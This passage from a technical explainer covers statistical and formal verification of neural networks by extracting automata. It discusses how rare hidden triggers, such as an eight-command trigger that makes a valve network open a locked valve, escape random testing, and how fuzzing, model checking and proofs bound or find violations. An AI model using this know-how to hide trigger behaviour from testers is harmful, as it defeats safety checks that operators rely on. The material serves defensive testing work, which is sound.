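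The difference was larger when Smetsers and colleagues used inputs from the fuzzer as equivalence checks. For one program from the previous year's competition, the W-method produced an automaton with 21 states after 52 million queries and found one of 23 errors. With inputs from a day of fuzzing, the learner produced an automaton with 7,402 states after about 459,000 queries and found 21 of the errors. Most of this program's errors were evidently hard to reach from the states the learner knew, but the path to them was visible in the code.

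This advantage does not carry over directly to neural networks. A standard network does the same arithmetic for all words of the same length, so its code coverage is the same whether or not a word is close to the trigger. A fuzzer would need a substitute for code coverage, such as a record of which internal units are active. In the valve network, a tester could see progress by recording the exact value of the unit that counts matches, but not by recording only whether the count had passed 7.5. Even in an ordinary program, a fuzzer can miss a trigger if the code hashes all eight commands and compares the result with a stored value in one step.

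### When a small rate is enough

Risk is probability times harm, so a tester doesn't always need to find every disagreement. Suppose a network sorts a million parcels a day and each wrongly sorted parcel costs €1 to redirect. A disagreement rate of at most 0.001 then limits the expected cost of disagreements to €1,000 a day. Searching for a disagreement that affects one parcel in 100 million would waste money.

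The argument needs an upper limit on the harm. For the valve, a sample of 11,537 words with no disagreements limits the disagreement rate to about 0.026%. If a failure could cause a loss of €10 million, this limits the expected harm only to €2,600 per run, which is useless. If a separate pressure-relief device keeps the damage below €1,000, the same sample limits the expected harm to €0.26 per run. The device reduces the risk from every trigger, including those no test has found. Some failures have no such upper limit on harm. Wu and Hilton, for example, are concerned with behaviour so catastrophic that it must not happen even once.

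The argument also holds only if the tester knows how people will use the network. If the valve only ever receives 500 fixed command sequences, running the network on all 500 is a complete test. If the trigger is part of a daily start-up routine, it is common in use despite being rare among random words, and one day of recorded commands will reveal it. But an attacker who knows the trigger will enter it, however rare it is among random words.

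## From an agreement check to a claim about safety

A model checker can prove that the three-state valve automaton never opens a locked valve. The network opens one after the trigger, but the automaton would still pass almost any random check. Together, the proof and a passed check therefore put an upper limit on how often the network breaks the rule, but they don't prove that it never does.

### How a verified property carries over

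Let P be the set of words that a safety rule allows the network to accept. All other words are forbidden, and the network violates the rule whenever it accepts one. Suppose a model checker has proved that the automaton accepts no forbidden word, and the automaton has passed a random check with error ε and confidence 1 − δ. Mayr and colleagues prove what follows for the network:

1. Take any word on which the network violates the rule. The word is forbidden, and the network accepts it.
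2. The automaton accepts no forbidden word, so it rejects this one. The network and the automaton therefore disagree on it.
3. Every violation is thus a disagreement, so a word drawn from D is at most as likely to be a violation as a disagreement. With confidence 1 − δ, that probability is at most ε.

When the model checker proves that the automaton never violates a rule, the agreement check shows only that the network rarely violates it on inputs drawn from D. The probability of a violation is at most ε for every such rule, however serious a violation would be. The probability that the network violates any of these rules is also at most ε, because every violation is an input on which the network and the automaton disagree. A tester can therefore verify a hundred rules on one automaton without lowering the confidence in the bound.

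The proof uses only words that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. It therefore still holds if the automaton also accepts words that the network rejects, although such an automaton is more likely to fail the model check. Khmelnitsky and colleagues prove their version of the result from this one-sided condition.

The bound is trivial if the forbidden words together have a probability below ε under D, because every network then satisfies it, even one that accepts all words. In that case, it is better to draw only forbidden words and count how many the network accepts. If it accepts none of 3,000, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than about 0.1% of forbidden words drawn in this way.

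A similar loss occurs with language models and weighted automata. Agarwal and colleagues call a pass of their identity test a "certificate of abstraction" that makes it possible to verify safety properties through the automaton. But if the automaton never produces forbidden words, a small L1 distance shows only that the network rarely produces them.

### From one word to a long run

The bound ε applies to a single word, but people usually care about what happens over months of use. If the violation rate is exactly ε and the words are independent, the probability of at least one violation in n words is 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

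| Violation rate ε | 100 words | 10,000 words | 1 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 99.995% | practically 100% |
| 0.00005 | 0.5% | 39% | practically 100% |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

The second row uses the smallest ε in the experiments by Mayr and colleagues. Even at that rate, a violation is almost certain within a million words. The risk δ applies only once per extraction, so it does not grow as the network processes more words.

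With δ = 0.01, a single check at the rate in the last row needs about 460 million words. A small network that takes one millisecond per word can process them in about five days, so the test is feasible if D matches the network's use.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli argued that statistical methods require an infeasible amount of testing for real-time software that lives depend on. For example, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a billion hours of operation takes about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, of testing without a failure.

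When a network chooses its outputs at random, there is another probability to consider, the chance that a property holds on any one run for a given input. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Stathatos and colleagues (2026) examined a transformer that generates sequences of operations and got every sequence in its test set right. They point out that a system that samples will eventually select unlikely operations, even though it would never do so if it always took the most likely one. They therefore estimate the share of inputs for which a property holds with at least a chosen probability θ. With θ = 0.999, an input can meet this standard and still have a 63% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 runs.

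### False alarms from the automaton

The opposite failure occurs when the automaton breaks a rule that the network obeys. Mayr and colleagues found this with a cruise-controller network that classified 99.91% of its 16,000 test sequences correctly. The rule was that the driver must accelerate before braking, and accelerate again before braking a second time.

Three of the four automata they extracted at ε = 0.01 broke the rule, as did two of the three at ε = 0.001. For each of these five, the model checker produced forbidden sequences that the automaton accepted, but the network rejected them all. The researchers then drew 2 million random sequences for each automaton and found no forbidden sequence that both the automaton and the network accepted.

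All five automata exceeded the cap on states in Bounded-L*, so they had no guarantee at the requested ε. The study therefore does not show how often an automaton that passes its check raises a false alarm. The 2 million sequences also tested only the violations each automaton predicted, so they could not reveal any that the automaton missed.

A passed check limits only the total probability of false alarms. A false alarm is a forbidden word that the automaton accepts and the network rejects, so it is a disagreement, and disagreements have a total probability of at most ε under D. If ε is 0.01 and the forbidden words that the automaton accepts have a total probability of 0.03 under D, the network must accept forbidden words with a probability of at least 0.02. If the total is only 0.005, every alarm may be false, and the tester has to run the network on these words to look for one that it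 also accepts.

### Learning the violations directly

To avoid false alarms, Mayr and colleagues use L* to learn the set of violations instead of the network's language. To answer a membership query, a program runs the network on the word and returns 1 only if the network accepts the word and the rule forbids it. This method doesn't require an automaton of the whole network or a model checker, and the rule can be any program that classifies words.

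If the resulting automaton accepts any word, the network certainly violates the rule. An accepting state exists only if its access word has a 1 in the observation table, and L* writes a 1 only after the network has accepted a forbidden word, so the table contains an actual violation. *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) notes that a tester who only wants to know whether the rule holds can stop at the first 1. Continuing gives an automaton that approximates the whole set of violations. Some words it accepts may not be real violations, but those with a 1 in the table are.

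An empty result is much weaker evidence. If L* never finds a violation, its hypothesis remains a one-state automaton that rejects every word, so the equivalence check is only a random search for violations. For a network that obeys the rule, the method is therefore no stronger than plain random testing. It gives the usual bound that, with confidence 1 − δ, a word drawn from D is a violation with probability at most ε.

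The Dyck-2 network shows how an empty result can mislead. At ε = 0.005, one of five runs on the same network found that it accepted unbalanced words. The reported times imply that the other four took at most 0.03 seconds in total, so they almost certainly returned the empty automaton. Those four results wrongly implied that the network had no violations, though violations may well be rare.

Learning the violations instead of the network's whole language also makes guided testing less useful. An automaton of the whole language has access words that take the network far from its initial state, and the tester can start from these. The automaton of violations is empty until the first violation is found, so until then the tester has only the empty word to start from.

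### What the direct method found

The table shows averages over five runs for each rule, all with ε = 0.001. Confidence was 99% for the cruise controller and the online shop, and 99.9% for the other two networks.

| Network and rule | First violation | Whole run | Words in last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise controller: accelerate before braking | none | 0.08 s | 6,685 |
| Online shop: no purchase with an empty cart | 0.7 s | 103 s | 9,181 |
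| Online shop: no two purchases in a row | 37 s | 428 s | 8,765 |
| Hadoop logs: no unseen message types in normal logs | 1.3 s | 456 s | 12,037 |
| Hadoop logs: at most five messages of types 4 and 21 in normal logs | none | 254 s | 8,295 |
| DNA: a TATA box in every accepted sequence | none | 66 s | 8,295 |

In the online-shop study, Mayr and colleagues deliberately added sequences that broke both rules to the 100,000 training sequences and trained the network until it reproduced them. The direct method found violations of both rules, though apparently not in every run. At ε = 0.01, the shortest run for the rule against two purchases in a row took 0.002 seconds, so it almost certainly returned the empty automaton. One of the resulting automata shows a customer opening a session, viewing the list of products and buying from an empty cart. In that automaton, the fault appears whenever someone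 views the list during an open session, which helps a developer see the cause.

Finding one violation of a rule can be much quicker than describing all of them. For the empty-cart rule, finding the first violation took less than a second on average, but the whole run took 103 seconds. Extracting an automaton of the entire network took only 8 seconds, so learning only the violations does not always save time. The study also gives little information about rare faults, since the network had learned these violations from examples in its training data.

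The Hadoop network, which classifies file-system logs, accepted logs with unseen message types as normal, although it made no such mistake on its test set. The automaton from one run at ε = 0.01 shows that an unseen type can appear among the first two messages of a log that the network classifies as normal.

The other Hadoop result may be trivial, though it looks reassuring. Under the rule, a normal log contains at most five messages of types 4 and 21 combined. If the check used random logs of ten messages with all 29 types equally likely, about one log in 56,000 would exceed this limit. Even a network that classified every log as normal would then have a violation rate far below ε = 0.001, and it would pass a check on 8,295 logs 86% of the time.

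The DNA network decides whether a sequence of 50 letters contains a TATA box, a short stretch that marks where a gene's transcription starts. Mayr and colleagues defined it as six letters at a fixed position with more A's and T's than C's and G's. Extracting an automaton from this network never finished, but the direct method did, even at ε = 0.0001, where the last check used 105,967 sequences. About two thirds of random sequences have no TATA box under this definition, so the sample contained many sequences that the network should reject. But a network that rejected everything would also have passed, because the rule restricts only what the network accepts. A tester should also check that the network accepts every sequence with a TATA box.

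### Replaying each alarm on the network

Khmelnitsky and colleagues instead use false alarms to improve the automaton. They learn the network's language with L* and model-check every hypothesis. When the model checker finds a forbidden word that the hypothesis accepts, they run the network on it. If the network also accepts the word, they have found a real violation. If the network rejects it, the word is a false alarm, and they give it to L* as a counterexample.

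They tested this on 30 networks trained on random DFAs, with 138 specifications in total and a limit of ten minutes per run.

| Method | Specifications with a violation found | Average time | Average length of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 symbols |
| Extracting an automaton, then model-checking it | 30 | 444 s | 7 symbols |
| Model-checking every hypothesis | 109 | 21 s | 11 symbols |

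Plain random testing found violations of the most specifications, so a tester who only wants to know whether a violation exists may not need an automaton. But model-checking every hypothesis was more than four times faster, and the violations it found were a tenth as long. Shorter violations are easier to understand, and the automaton can show how to extend them. In one case the network wrongly accepted *abcee*, and *abce* formed a loop in the automaton. When the researchers repeated the loop up to 100 times, the network wrongly accepted every resulting word. They found loops that produced many violations for 81 of the 109 specifications.

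### Proof in place of sampling

Proofs about an extracted automaton can establish more than model-checking a rule does. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks to carry out algorithms, extracted automata from them and proved the automata correct on inputs of any length.

Their networks work on an unlimited grid of cells. At each step the network reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to another cell. Its hidden state h is a short list of numbers, and each symbol x has three matrices, A[x], B[x] and C[x]. The network multiplies h by A[x] to get the next hidden state. The largest entry of B[x]h determines what it writes, and the largest entry of C[x]h determines where it moves.

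This design makes a finite automaton a plausible description of the network. A recurrent network that checks brackets has to store the number of open brackets in its hidden state, so an automaton describing it may need ever more states. This network can keep unlimited information on the grid, so its hidden state only has to record which part of the procedure it is carrying out. Training also showed it more than usual, including every symbol that a correct program read and wrote and every move the program made, though not the program's internal states.

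The most ambitious network simulates Turing machines, simple models of a computer that can run any algorithm. It has 15 hidden values and 4,335 parameters, and it learned from 75 recorded runs of five programs on inputs of up to five symbols. In testing, it handled ten programs, five of them new, on inputs of 500 symbols. One of these test runs took 15.3 million steps without a mistake.

Tests like these cannot prove that the network is right on every input. For ordinary DFAs, agreement up to a certain length proves equivalence. But Papazov and colleagues show that no algorithm can compute such a length for every pair of automata working on an unlimited grid. They also built a faulty 14-state automaton for binary addition that takes the same steps as the correct 11-state one on all 196 pairs of numbers with up to three digits. On 1111 + 1, the faulty automaton stops at the fourth digit without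 finishing the sum.

The extraction procedure ran each network on sample inputs, recorded its hidden states and grouped those that lay close together. It merged groups when the same symbol led from one group to several others. If a merged group required two different actions for the same symbol, the procedure started again with a smaller distance for grouping. For the network that simulates Turing machines, the extracted graph stopped changing after 23 of 100 sampled runs. Combining equivalent states left 44.

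A graph that has stopped changing over a finite number of runs may still change in later ones. Even if the last 77 runs counted as independent random draws, the probability that a new run changes the graph could be as high as 3.8%, at 95% confidence. All 100 inputs also had five symbols, so they didn't test other lengths. For decimal multiplication, the graph was still changing shortly before the 1,870th of 2,000 runs, so stopping at 1,800 would have given the wrong graph.

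The researchers used a second extraction method on a version of the network whose matrices contain probabilities. They first pushed these probabilities towards 0 and 1 with extra training, which they call annealing. They then kept only the most likely next state, symbol and move in each case, which gives an automaton directly.

The researchers proved that eight extracted automata are equivalent to the intended algorithms. Five of the automata came from the grouping method and three from annealing. The proofs cover binary and decimal addition and multiplication, and the simulation of Turing machines. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and the researchers verified them.

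Each proof divides the correct algorithm into phases and lists which states of the extracted automaton correspond to each phase. For every phase and every symbol that can occur there, the two machines must write the same symbol, make the same move and enter corresponding states. If they start in corresponding states, they then agree at every later step. For the 44-state automaton, a program carried out the 160 checks this required. A further argument shows that no valid input leads outside the listed phases.

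All eight proofs are about the extracted automata rather than the trained networks, with or without annealing. The 44-state automaton has no arrow for a blank cell at the start, because no sampled run began with one, although the network would do something on that input. The theorem for this automaton therefore excludes empty inputs, while the automaton from annealing covers them.

Papazov and colleagues state two assumptions still needed for a claim about the networks themselves. They support both with experiments but have proved neither. The grouping method assumes that no further valid run would change the graph. Annealing assumes that the network's hidden state always stays close to the one that represents the automaton's current state. If the correct action outscores every other by at least μ in the representative state, and the two hidden states are at most η apart, this lead shrinks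 by at most η in the network's actual state. Rounding can change each score by up to ρ, so the network acts correctly whenever μ is greater than η + 2ρ.

With annealing, small errors can add up. In the annealed network that simulates Turing machines, the largest probability in every column was above 1 − 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. If each step moved 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ of the probability to wrong states and none of it returned, the correct state would still hold more than half after 2.9 million steps. In exact arithmetic, this guarantees correct actions up to that point but not beyond it, so it doesn't cover the whole 15.3-million-step run. Longer annealing made the remaining probabilities far smaller, but not zero.

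### What an ordinary network would need

To prove that a network obeys a safety rule, it is enough to model-check the extracted automaton against the rule and prove that the network always agrees with the automaton. A proof that the network matches a known algorithm is unnecessary. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which every symbol leads from each known hidden state to a known one, so a finite set represents all the network's possible internal states.

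In practice, hidden states are usually close to one another but not identical, so a proof must assign each automaton state a region of hidden states that all give the same verdict as that state. The initial hidden state must lie in the start state's region, and reading any symbol must move every hidden state in a region into the region of the automaton's next state. By induction, the network and the automaton then agree on every word. The hidden-state search by Weiss and colleagues follows only one hidden state per cell, so it does not establish this.

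Suppose the regions are balls of radius 0.2, reading a symbol at least halves the distance between any two hidden states in a ball, and the centre of each ball lands within 0.1 of the next centre. Every hidden state in the ball then lands within 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 of the next centre, which is inside the next ball, so the proof works. If reading a symbol can leave distances unchanged, the bound is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which exceeds the radius. A larger radius doesn't help, because the bound is always 0.1 more than the radius.

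Such proofs are difficult for ordinary recurrent networks because their updates are not simple matrix multiplications. A program can enclose the possible results in a larger region that is easier to compute, but the excess grows with each step. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that existing tools rely on restrictive assumptions or on enclosures so coarse that the result may be inconclusive. They instead sample the hidden states that a trained network reaches and estimate how often it misbehaves, with a bound on the error, so the guarantee is again statistical.

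Enclosing only the behaviour that a tester has observed is much easier. The algorithm in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) guarantees an automaton that covers every sampled run of a network, but other runs may fall outside it. Papazov and colleagues also trained standard recurrent networks on binary arithmetic, and these handled very long numbers too, but none of the eight proofs covers an automaton extracted from them. No finite set of regions can work for a network that counts brackets without limit. A transformer has more internal values for longer words, so it would need a different kind of proof.

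Sometimes a proof about the network is unnecessary. If the rule is a program that can classify any word, as in all the case studies by Mayr and colleagues, an operator can run it alongside the network and block every acceptance the rule forbids. The combined system then never violates the rule, whatever the network has learned. The operator can also replace the network with an extracted automaton that satisfies the rule, though the automaton may classify up to a share ε of words from D differently. Neither option prevents wrong rejections, which can also be dangerous, for instance if a controller ignores a command to brake.
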